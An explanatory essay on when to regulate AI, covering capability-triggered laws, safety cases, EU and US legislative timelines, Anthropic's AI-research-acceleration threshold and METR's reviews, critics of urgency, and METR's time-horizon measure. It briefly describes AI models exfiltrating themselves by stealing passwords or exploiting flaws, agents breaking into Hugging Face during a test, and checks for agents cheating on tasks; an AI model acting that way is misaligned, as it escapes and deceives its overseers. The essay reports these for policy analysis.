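Their solution was to make the expensive measures conditional. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones, and would relax if progress slowed. For example, a law could require a developer to protect its model against hackers working for a foreign state, but only once the model can break into well-defended computer systems unaided. A legislator who expects such a model in 2027 and one who expects it in 2060 can both vote for this law, because the second believes it will cost companies nothing for decades. Amodei (2023) made a slightly different recommendation in his July 2023 Senate testimony, which was to set policy for where the technology would be in two to three years. Following that advice requires a good forecast, while using milestones only requires someone to notice when a model has reached one.

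Bengio and colleagues knew that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one, because a model that fails in one setting may succeed in a slightly different one or after further training. They therefore wanted wide safety margins, with the burden of proof on developers.

A developer would meet this burden by writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. To argue that a model can't copy itself out of the laboratory, for example, the developer would list the ways it might do so, such as stealing a password or exploiting a software flaw. The developer would then give the test result or barrier that rules out each one, and state what finding would prove the argument wrong. Outside auditors would look for flaws in the argument. Companies already write safety cases for aircraft, medical devices and defense software.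 The work required also grows with a model's capabilities, since it is easy to show that a weak model is safe but much harder to show it for a strong one.

An aircraft maker can rely on well-understood physics and decades of accident records, while an AI developer would have to rely largely on tests that Bengio and colleagues consider unreliable. The developer of a very capable model may therefore be unable to make a convincing safety case. Still, if the rule had put the burden of proof on OpenAI for Astra, its testers' uncertainty about the model's safety would have been a reason to hold it back.

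Bengio and colleagues also asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This request doesn't depend on AI reaching a certain capability level, because research takes a long time and may not succeed. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety. They based the figure of a third on their judgment of the stakes, not the cost of any particular program. Eligible work ranges from understanding the inner workings of models to reducing bias and defending against cyberattacks, so a company could get partway to a third by relabeling existing work.

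### The evidence dilemma

Officials who act early have to act on thin evidence, so their measures may turn out to be needless or aimed at the wrong danger. If they wait for good evidence, the harm may come first. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, calls this the "evidence dilemma".

The second edition, published in February 2026, attributes the dilemma to AI capabilities changing within months, while evidence about their harms and about which safeguards work takes much longer to gather. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. More testing would only partly help, because pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use.

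The first edition, published in January 2025, had the same problem, and the team published an update later that year. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain that reasoning models, which were new when they wrote the first edition, had since become everyday tools. Between January and August, the length of software task that the best systems could complete half the time grew from about 40 minutes to more than two hours. An official who relied on the first edition that autumn was using a figure too low by a factor of three.

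Whether the dilemma favors acting early depends on which mistake people could correct afterward. A legislature can repeal a bad law, but it often doesn't, because the agencies and compliance departments built around it want to keep it. Some harm from AI might be impossible to reverse. Capability triggers are meant to avoid both mistakes by having rules written early but applied only once a model reaches a set milestone. Someone still has to show that a model has reached the milestone, though, and that evidence can also arrive late.

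### How long the laws took

The European Union has the longest record. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with rules that depended on how people used a system. The proposal set strict duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but did not cover general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which came out a year and a half later. EU governments added provisions on such models in December 2022, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

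The first draft is a good example of a rule aimed at the wrong target, but it gave legislators something to amend. From December 2022, they needed three years and eight months to get enforceable rules on general-purpose models, and they would probably have needed longer without a bill already under way.

The EU's high-risk duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law took effect that postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July. The Commission's main reason for a delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Bengio and colleagues wanted requirements to relax if AI progress slowed, but the EU postponed these duties while progress was fast. The comparison isn't exact, because the duties concern particular uses of AI rather than the abilities of frontier models. The delay still suggests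 that when a law has a start date or a trigger, people need to finish the technical details before it takes effect.

| Measure | First proposed | Takes effect | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: enforcement for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act: high-risk duties | April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6 years 7 months to 7 years 3 months |
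| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |

The AI Act has a trigger for the strongest models. If training a model takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer has to test it for dangers and reduce them. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor guide to ability. If algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year, then after three years a developer can match a model trained at the threshold with about a sixteenth of the computing power (2.5³ ≈ 16), and the presumption won't apply. The Commission can change the threshold or add individual models, but this requires officials to keep monitoring new models, so the trigger isn't really automatic.

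The United States moved faster, but with less lasting results. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and gave the government 90 days to put the requirement into effect. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, on January 20, 2025.

State legislatures took one to two years to pass AI safety laws. California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety rules and report serious incidents, took one year, or almost two counting from the stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. New York's law is similar. Neither law gives officials a general power to hold back a model they consider dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that required risk reports will restrain a company that wants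 to game them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another that it actually follows.

In the White House accord of September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. The accord needed no legislation, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

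In this small set of cases, the faster measures either required less or were easier to undo. Only the AI Act lets officials order a company to withdraw a frontier model, and it took more than five years. Congress had barely begun work on anything comparable. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving far faster than political institutions. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In November he was still offering what he called an early outline of possible legislation.

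These lead times matter in deciding whether to act now, but they can be shorter. A legislature can move quickly after a disaster, and part of the EU's five years went into deciding what to regulate, which other governments can now copy. Once a law with a capability trigger is in place, officials need only enough time to detect the capability and apply the rule.

### If-then commitments and Anthropic's threshold

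Bengio and colleagues expected a gap before any law took effect. To cover it, they asked the major companies for if-then commitments that were detailed and open to independent scrutiny. In these, a company promises to take a specific safety measure if a specific dangerous capability appears in a model. Anthropic had already published a set of such commitments, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own.

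In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its original policy's pledge to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Its reasoning about rivals may be correct, but a pledge to pause is most useful when companies are racing, so an exception for close races removes much of its value.

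The policy still has thresholds, and in November 2026 Anthropic reached the one for the automation of AI research. There are two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, and Anthropic does not think it is close to that. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", meaning two years' worth of normal progress in one year.

Suppose Anthropic's models normally gain 10 points a year on some index and then gain 20. That doubling alone would not be enough. It must also be plausible that AI did a substantial part of the extra work, so a gain that came mostly from hiring or more computing power doesn't count. The trend must also seem likely to bring still more acceleration if it continues. The company also has to decide what "normal" means. According to Zinner, the policy compares the current pace both with what Anthropic would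 expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. If that fastest earlier pace was 12 points a year, a gain of 20 doubles the expected pace of 10 but falls short of the 24 needed to double the earlier one.

METR had earlier reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. It agreed that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but did not think the report supported that conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the chance that research would accelerate greatly before it was fully automated. By August Anthropic had changed the threshold itself, according to the list of policy changes in its *Risk Report* (2026). Correcting a poor definition is sensible, but a company that can rewrite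 its own threshold is not tightly bound by it.

In the August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, still described the new model's effect on its research as in line with current trends. METR had seen the unredacted August report, and its *Review of the “Risks from automated R&D” section in Anthropic’s Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the researchers involved at both METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking that those models had not crossed the threshold.

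On the imaginary index, 1.97 corresponds to a gain of 19.7 points and 2 to a gain of 20. No benchmark is precise enough to distinguish those gains, and METR's estimate for October was only about two, with 1.3 or 3 also possible. When the measurement is this uncertain, even an exact threshold leaves much to the judgment of whoever makes the decision. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold looked as if it had "already been crossed".

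Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, replied the same day in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say how much. He did not say whether the company had crossed the line. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and of where it stood under the policy, along with new steps on safety and security.

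Anthropic then made two statements that seemed to conflict. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, it judged that the model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. A day later, in an amended share prospectus, it announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner argues that both can be true, because the first is about one model and the second about where the company's research is heading. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with the first statement because METR had estimated a near-doubling only days before.

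Two days later Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies that sell shares are liable for misleading investors, which may be why the clearest statement appeared in the prospectus. In an October version of the prospectus, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and on November 2 it added that this had already happened. The report McCandlish promised does not appear to have come out by early December.

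Anthropic's way of making the decision has some merit, because benchmark scores reflect research that was finished months earlier, and a company that waits for them to double will act late. Anthropic's policy allows it to act on what it expects, and it did so. But outsiders can't check an expectation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but a government inspector with access to the full evidence could address it without publishing anything.

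It is also unclear what crossing the threshold has changed. For this stage, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to watch it for threats from both people and models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' behavior. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company was supposed to have taken specific steps of this kind by the time it reached the threshold. In the prospectus, the company wrote only that it was evaluating the implications.

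On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In the same essay he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. He also reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during the delay to its next training run. Many may have been minor, but that is a large number for a company that had planned to have strong security by then. Amodei presented these measures as voluntary first steps toward the legislation he wants, so it is hard to tell how much the threshold influenced them.

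## The case that the urgency is misplaced

Anthropic's threshold, Christiano's pause and the laws with capability triggers are all based on the assumption that a much stronger model would soon have large effects outside the laboratory. Some critics expect those effects to take decades. Others object that warnings about future systems distract from harm companies are already doing, and still others think slowing AI is more dangerous than not slowing it. These critics disagree with each other about as much as they disagree with Bengio or Amodei, because they reject different parts of the argument for early action.

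### AI as normal technology

The best-developed alternative is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think it will probably spread the way electricity, the internet and other powerful technologies did, and that people can manage its dangers by similar means. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, even if the models improve very fast.

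The argument depends on separating methods, applications and adoption. Methods are the underlying techniques and models, such as GPT-4. Applications are the products that companies build with them, such as a program that drafts contracts. Adoption is people and organizations using those products and changing how they work. Each has its own limit on how fast it can change, so a laboratory could double a model's test scores in a year without any law firm working differently.

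How fast AI methods improve depends on chips, money and whether researchers explore enough new ideas. Researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades. But Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on these limits, because they think their argument holds however fast methods improve.

AI applications are slower to develop because a product has to work reliably where mistakes are costly, and often it can only become reliable by being used there. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets the cars drive in harder conditions and collect better data. This process took more than two decades because no company could safely put thousands of unreliable cars on the road to learn from their crashes. Many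 organizations also haven't written down the knowledge developers need, so developers may have to repeat the loop in each one.

A product can also fail in ways that testing misses. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made.

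The main comparison for adoption is electrification, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The gains came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. This took nearly 40 years from the opening of Thomas Edison's first central power station. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to require the same kind of reorganization. They also expect people to move to tasks that machines can't yet do, so most of the economy wouldn't become automatic all at once.

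Critics of the 2023 argument accept that capabilities are growing fast and that laws take years, but they reject the inference that the consequences will also come fast. If the harm in the earlier example took fifteen years rather than two to become too hard to undo, a government could wait until it saw the harm and still finish its four-year law in time.

The comparison with electricity has limits. Electric companies had to string wires to every factory, while a new model reaches hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this probably makes adoption slightly faster, but they argue that access was only one of many steps. That seems right about electrification, where rebuilding the factories took longest. It is harder to say whether AI can speed up the rebuilding itself. Unlike an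 electric motor, a language model can help with that work, at least by writing the training manual and the new software.

### How far AI has spread

In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, according to a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most of them used it only occasionally, so AI assisted just 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. If each assisted hour produces a quarter more work, productivity across the whole economy rises by 0.125 to 0.875 percent.

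More recent figures come from the US Census Bureau, which regularly surveys a rotating sample of about 1.2 million businesses. It first asked whether a firm had used AI in producing goods or services, and later broadened the question to any business function, such as marketing or accounting. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported recent answers to the broader question in August 2026. The same month, the consulting firm McKinsey published the 2026 results of its yearly survey, *The state of AI*, in which it asks companies about profits as well as AI use.

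| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Census, original question: firms using AI to produce goods or services | 3.7% (September 2023) | 9.7% (August 2025) |
| Census, broadened question: firms using AI in any business function | 18% | 22% (eight months later) |
| McKinsey: firms with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling up AI agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) |
| McKinsey: firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | about the same | 37% (2026) |

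A change in the Census survey question accounts for most of the near-doubling in AI adoption that appears around the end of 2025 when the two series are joined. Within each series, growth is steady. On the broader question, adoption rises by half a percentage point a month, and at that rate half of American firms would be using AI by early 2031. It could take much longer for most firms to depend on AI, because the survey counts a firm whose owner drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that runs its warehouse with AI. However, most American firms are very small, and the share of workers whose employer uses AI may be well above the 22 percent of firms that use it.

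McKinsey's figures fit the normal-technology view quite well. Large companies' use of agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) grew much faster than AI's effect on profits. Still, profits are an imperfect measure of economic effect. If every firm in an industry saves money with AI and competition forces them all to cut prices, customers benefit but profits don't rise.

Software is the hardest test for this view, because AI writes code well and programmers were early to use it. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. If both percentages applied to the same team, it would be doing more than twice as much coding for each release (2.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.2). Something other than writing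 code must then be limiting releases, perhaps testing or deciding what to build. Faster programming also can't help much if users don't want more software. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, and the software industry has few regulators who could be causing the delay. But 30 percent more finished software is still a large gain by the usual standards of productivity.

### Faster routes around the bottlenecks

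The most common reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. In their 2025 guide, they answer that two months of curiosity about a free website is no evidence of how fast people change their work, and that a year later ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million. That was a reasonable point at the time, but it is weaker now. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, far too many to be curious early adopters.

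Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger on how people use AI. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to such a model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that companies have to do the hard work of building good products. It also suggests that a single software update can remove some barriers that look like stubborn habits.

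A stronger reply is that AI laboratories can adopt their own models quickly. A laboratory doesn't need a regulator's approval to use its new model, and its staff already know how the model works. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how quickly the company's own work changed. Until 2023 employees wrote code and documents much as they would at any technology company. For the next two years they copied short pieces of code from chatbots. Then agents began to write and edit whole files. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, which is otherwise sympathetic to the case for slow diffusion, also argues that court cases, old computer systems and political opposition slow the automation of the economy but have much less effect on a company improving its own models.

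The comparison with electrification offers little reassurance if the danger comes from inside a laboratory. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". The Hugging Face break-in during OpenAI's internal test does not fit that claim easily, because no customer had yet adopted the model. One could count running agents that can reach the internet as deployment, but then deployment would not have to wait for the slow steps that were supposed to provide time.

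Their main answer is that many limits on AI's power are outside the system, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. Even with a better model, people would still have to wait for a clinical trial to finish. They add in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

By late 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were paying more attention to the possibility of AI self-improvement. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) announced STABL, a research organization that will try to measure progress toward it. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their early tests suggest that agents can't yet do open-ended research, since expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced, but they plan to repeat the tests with each new generation. They also acknowledge that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable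 time, although they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. Narayanan still expected the effects of AI to arrive over "decades, not months or years" in a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*.

### Why they prefer resilience

The argument that AI will be adopted slowly applies poorly to criminals, who don't have to reorganize a company before using AI to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor grant this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson's essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, published that May. Thompson accepted their account of jobs and growth, but not of safety. He thought that AI was unlike earlier technologies because even its developers don't know what dangerous abilities a new model will have, and that this justified extraordinary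 measures, including limits on what companies may release.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society can absorb an attack and keep working, which they call resilience. Suppose a criminal asks a model for a persuasive email to a company's employee. The harm lies in the criminal's plan, and nothing in the request shows whether the email is for marketing or fraud. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest marketers. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen the defenses that protect the recipients, such as email filters, browser warnings and staff training. For biological weapons, they would screen purchases of the materials.

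"AI as Normal Technology" argues against relying on nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through measures such as licenses, export controls and bans on models that anyone can download. The knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread, and as training gets cheaper, governments would need ever harsher controls to contain it. If everyone had to depend on a few approved models, a flaw in one would expose all its users, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. If a model refuses to look for software flaws, people who want to fix those flaws can't use it to find them, while a determined attacker can train another model.

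Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would help whether or not they are right about AI. They want early warning systems, reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked for several of the same things in 2024, so a government could start on these without settling the larger dispute. Policy on open models, however, depends on that dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favor open models because they spread power and help defenders, but acknowledge that such models might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They also reject estimates of the probability of catastrophe as a basis for restricting people's freedom.

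Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to keep control of their AI systems partly because carelessness is bad for business. Waymo was cautious with its self-driving cars and leads its rivals on safety. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its license, and Uber, which was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. This evidence comes from an industry where anyone can see a crash and find out whose car was involved. They contrast it with social media, where it is very hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm, and competition has done little to improve safety. A break-in by AI agents is fairly easy to detect, at least afterward, but a company's gradual loss of control over its models might be much harder to notice.

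*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal, makes a similar argument, drawing on long experience with environmental politics. It finds little evidence that the agents at Hugging Face acted of their own volition, and it argues that new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones and need less sweeping remedies. It also acknowledges that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own. If so, a company should secure its test environment equally well whether or not its agents have volition.

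The weakness of resilience is that it also takes time to build. A hospital may need years to replace insecure software, and a government has to find the money first. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their May 2026 essay that governments have been reluctant to invest and, if they don't start, may be forced into measures that cost more and work less well. This is an argument for acting before the harm is visible, so they disagree with Bengio more about which measures to take than about when to begin.

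### Present harms and the firms responsible

Even if AI changes society slowly, existing products can already do harm. A legal scholar notes in a Jotwell review that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws about the harms of today's AI, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Another group of critics has always focused mainly on those harms.

On March 31, 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. Their statement was published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which Gebru had founded. The letter had cited their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", a name for language models that produce plausible strings of words without understanding them. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media. But they thought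 its talk of "powerful digital minds" was hype that drew attention to imaginary dangers instead of real ones.

They listed three kinds of harm that the letter left out. Companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data on a massive scale. Synthetic media were spreading, reproducing prejudice and making it harder to know what was true. Power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. Mitchell told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). She also found it unclear what would count as "more powerful than GPT-4", a serious practical problem for a pause that depends on that phrase.

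The most important argument Gebru and her co-authors make is that describing a model as a mind with intentions makes its mistakes seem to be the machine's responsibility, although a company chose its training data, released it and took the profits. They wanted the law to make companies disclose how they had built their models and answer for what the models produced. They also rejected the idea that society has to adapt to whatever the laboratories build. In their view the race was a series of business decisions, so regulation could change its direction as well as its speed. They wanted the people most affected, such as artists, gig workers and migrants, to have a say.

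These critics wanted governments to act now because they thought the harm was already visible, and they rejected the part of the 2023 argument that places it in the future. They also thought the argument's first premise exaggerated what the systems could do. That judgment now looks mistaken. By late 2026, AI agents had broken into a company's systems and produced new mathematics, and neither depends on whether the agents have minds.

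Researchers can test part of the claim that warnings about AI catastrophe distract from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did so in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Headlines about AI catastrophes made people more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public opinion but weaker evidence about legislatures, where a committee that devotes the spring to extinction has less time for wage theft. Many of the experts who signed the 2023 letter also worried about present harms, so the two camps' concerns overlapped more than their statements did.

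The argument about responsibility has held up better. In *Slippery slop*, written after the White House accord of September 2026, Lina Khan applied it to the new warnings from AI executives. Khan, who led the US Federal Trade Commission until 2025, compared the accord with Meta's self-regulation from about 2018. Jury trials later revealed that Meta had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. She wanted officials to use existing laws on defective products, negligence and deception, and to immediately hold executives accountable for the Hugging Face break-in.

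Existing law can be used without years of drafting, but courts mostly act after someone has been hurt, which is too late for harm that can't be undone. Khan therefore also asked Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies. She accused Amodei of proposing that the companies police themselves. The accusation is only partly fair, since he had asked for mandatory tests in June. They want much the same law on testing, but Khan would not give the companies the antitrust exemption he wants to let them coordinate a slowdown.

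### The cost of delay

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and the online education company Coursera, opposed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month moratorium. On Twitter he called it "a terrible idea", because people were already finding new uses for AI in education, health care and food, and better models would help more people. He thought only governments could enforce a pause, and that halting technologies they didn't understand would be bad policy. When Hinton and others signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI that May, Ng replied that AI would be part of the answer to pandemics, climate change and asteroids, so anyone who wanted humanity to survive should want AI to go faster.

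People who hold this view usually accept that AI is improving fast. They don't agree that acting early is the safer mistake, because they think delay and bad rules can also do lasting harm. In September 2026 President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The same month, ETV Bharat reported, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, which on his account a company can do without everyone else having to slow down.

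The lost benefits are easy to overlook because nobody knows who would have received them. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If automated cars could replace all human drivers and halve that number, each year of needless delay would lead to about 20,000 more deaths. The victims' families wouldn't know that a rule was partly to blame, but many people would hear about a death that an automated car caused.

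Hurrying can also delay benefits, as it did for Cruise. On a larger scale, Narayanan and Kapoor note that safety problems with nuclear power set off a backlash that badly limited its use in many countries. If a serious accident set off a similar backlash against AI in medicine, patients might go without its benefits for longer than they would under a six-month pause. The harm from a delay therefore has to be compared with the harm from the accidents it might prevent.

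The argument about China depends on the assumption that the country with the best models gains most of the power. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has found that countries differ greatly in how well they spread new technology through their economies, with large effects on their power and growth. If he is right, a country could fall a few months behind at the frontier and still gain more power than its rivals by using AI better. This is less true of hacking and weapons, where a small group can use a new model at once. A general slowdown of the frontier would therefore hurt the United States least in ordinary commerce and most in military competition, which Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out of their analysis.

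Of the arguments against urgency, the concern about premature rules has the most support from experience. The first draft of the EU's AI Act omitted general-purpose models. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a law may classify a whole field, such as insurance or hiring, as high-risk, even though its tasks range from rejecting an applicant to reading text from a scanned form. A company then faces the same paperwork for both and may drop the harmless use. They don't conclude that regulation and progress are opposed, since an American law passed in 2000 that made electronic signatures valid helped online commerce grow by letting people trust the contracts they signed.

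It is less clear that bad rules on AI last. Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order and the EU's postponement of its high-risk duties suggest that governments can weaken early rules more easily than this objection assumes. But these are only two cases, and neither had been in force long enough for companies and agencies to build much around it.

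## How fast AI capabilities are growing

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades no matter how fast the models improve. For anyone less sure of that, the rate of improvement matters, because a law that takes two years to pass may come early or late depending on how much better the models are by then. Ordinary test scores are a poor measure of this rate. There is no way to tell whether a rise from 40 to 80 percent on a mathematics test is a bigger step than the same rise on a programming test, and scores stop rising once models answer nearly everything correctly. METR avoids these problems by converting results into the length of the tasks a model can do. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines scores from many tests into a single index.

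### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's measure is the 50 percent time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. METR collects self-contained computer tasks that a program can mark automatically. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they range from seconds of work to more than 16 hours.
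2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks, it has to rely on estimates.
3. It gives the same tasks to an AI agent, usually six times each, and reviewers check the results for cheating.
4. It fits a curve of success rate against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve uses the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from one minute to two. It has the form

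p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t the time a person needs, h the model's time horizon and b a number for how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Suppose h is 16 hours and b is 1. The model then has an 80 percent chance of completing a 4-hour task and a 20 percent chance of completing a 64-hour one.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its public record of results, that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

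The 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks a model can do will therefore have a success rate well above half.

### From minutes to at least 16 hours

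The table gives METR's results for some of the best models since 2023. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Range | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | Before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | Before |
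| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | After |

The first five values come from a table that METR (2026) published in January, when it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. In March, METR (2026) reported a mistake in its regularization, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Fixing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and earlier models' by less. The corrected value for Opus 4.5 could therefore be as low as 256 minutes. The correction is small compared with the growth in the table, which is about 270-fold in three years.

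The last two ranges are very wide. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks and failed too few to show where its limit was. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which gives the range for Mythos Preview, notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR calls any measurement above that length unreliable.

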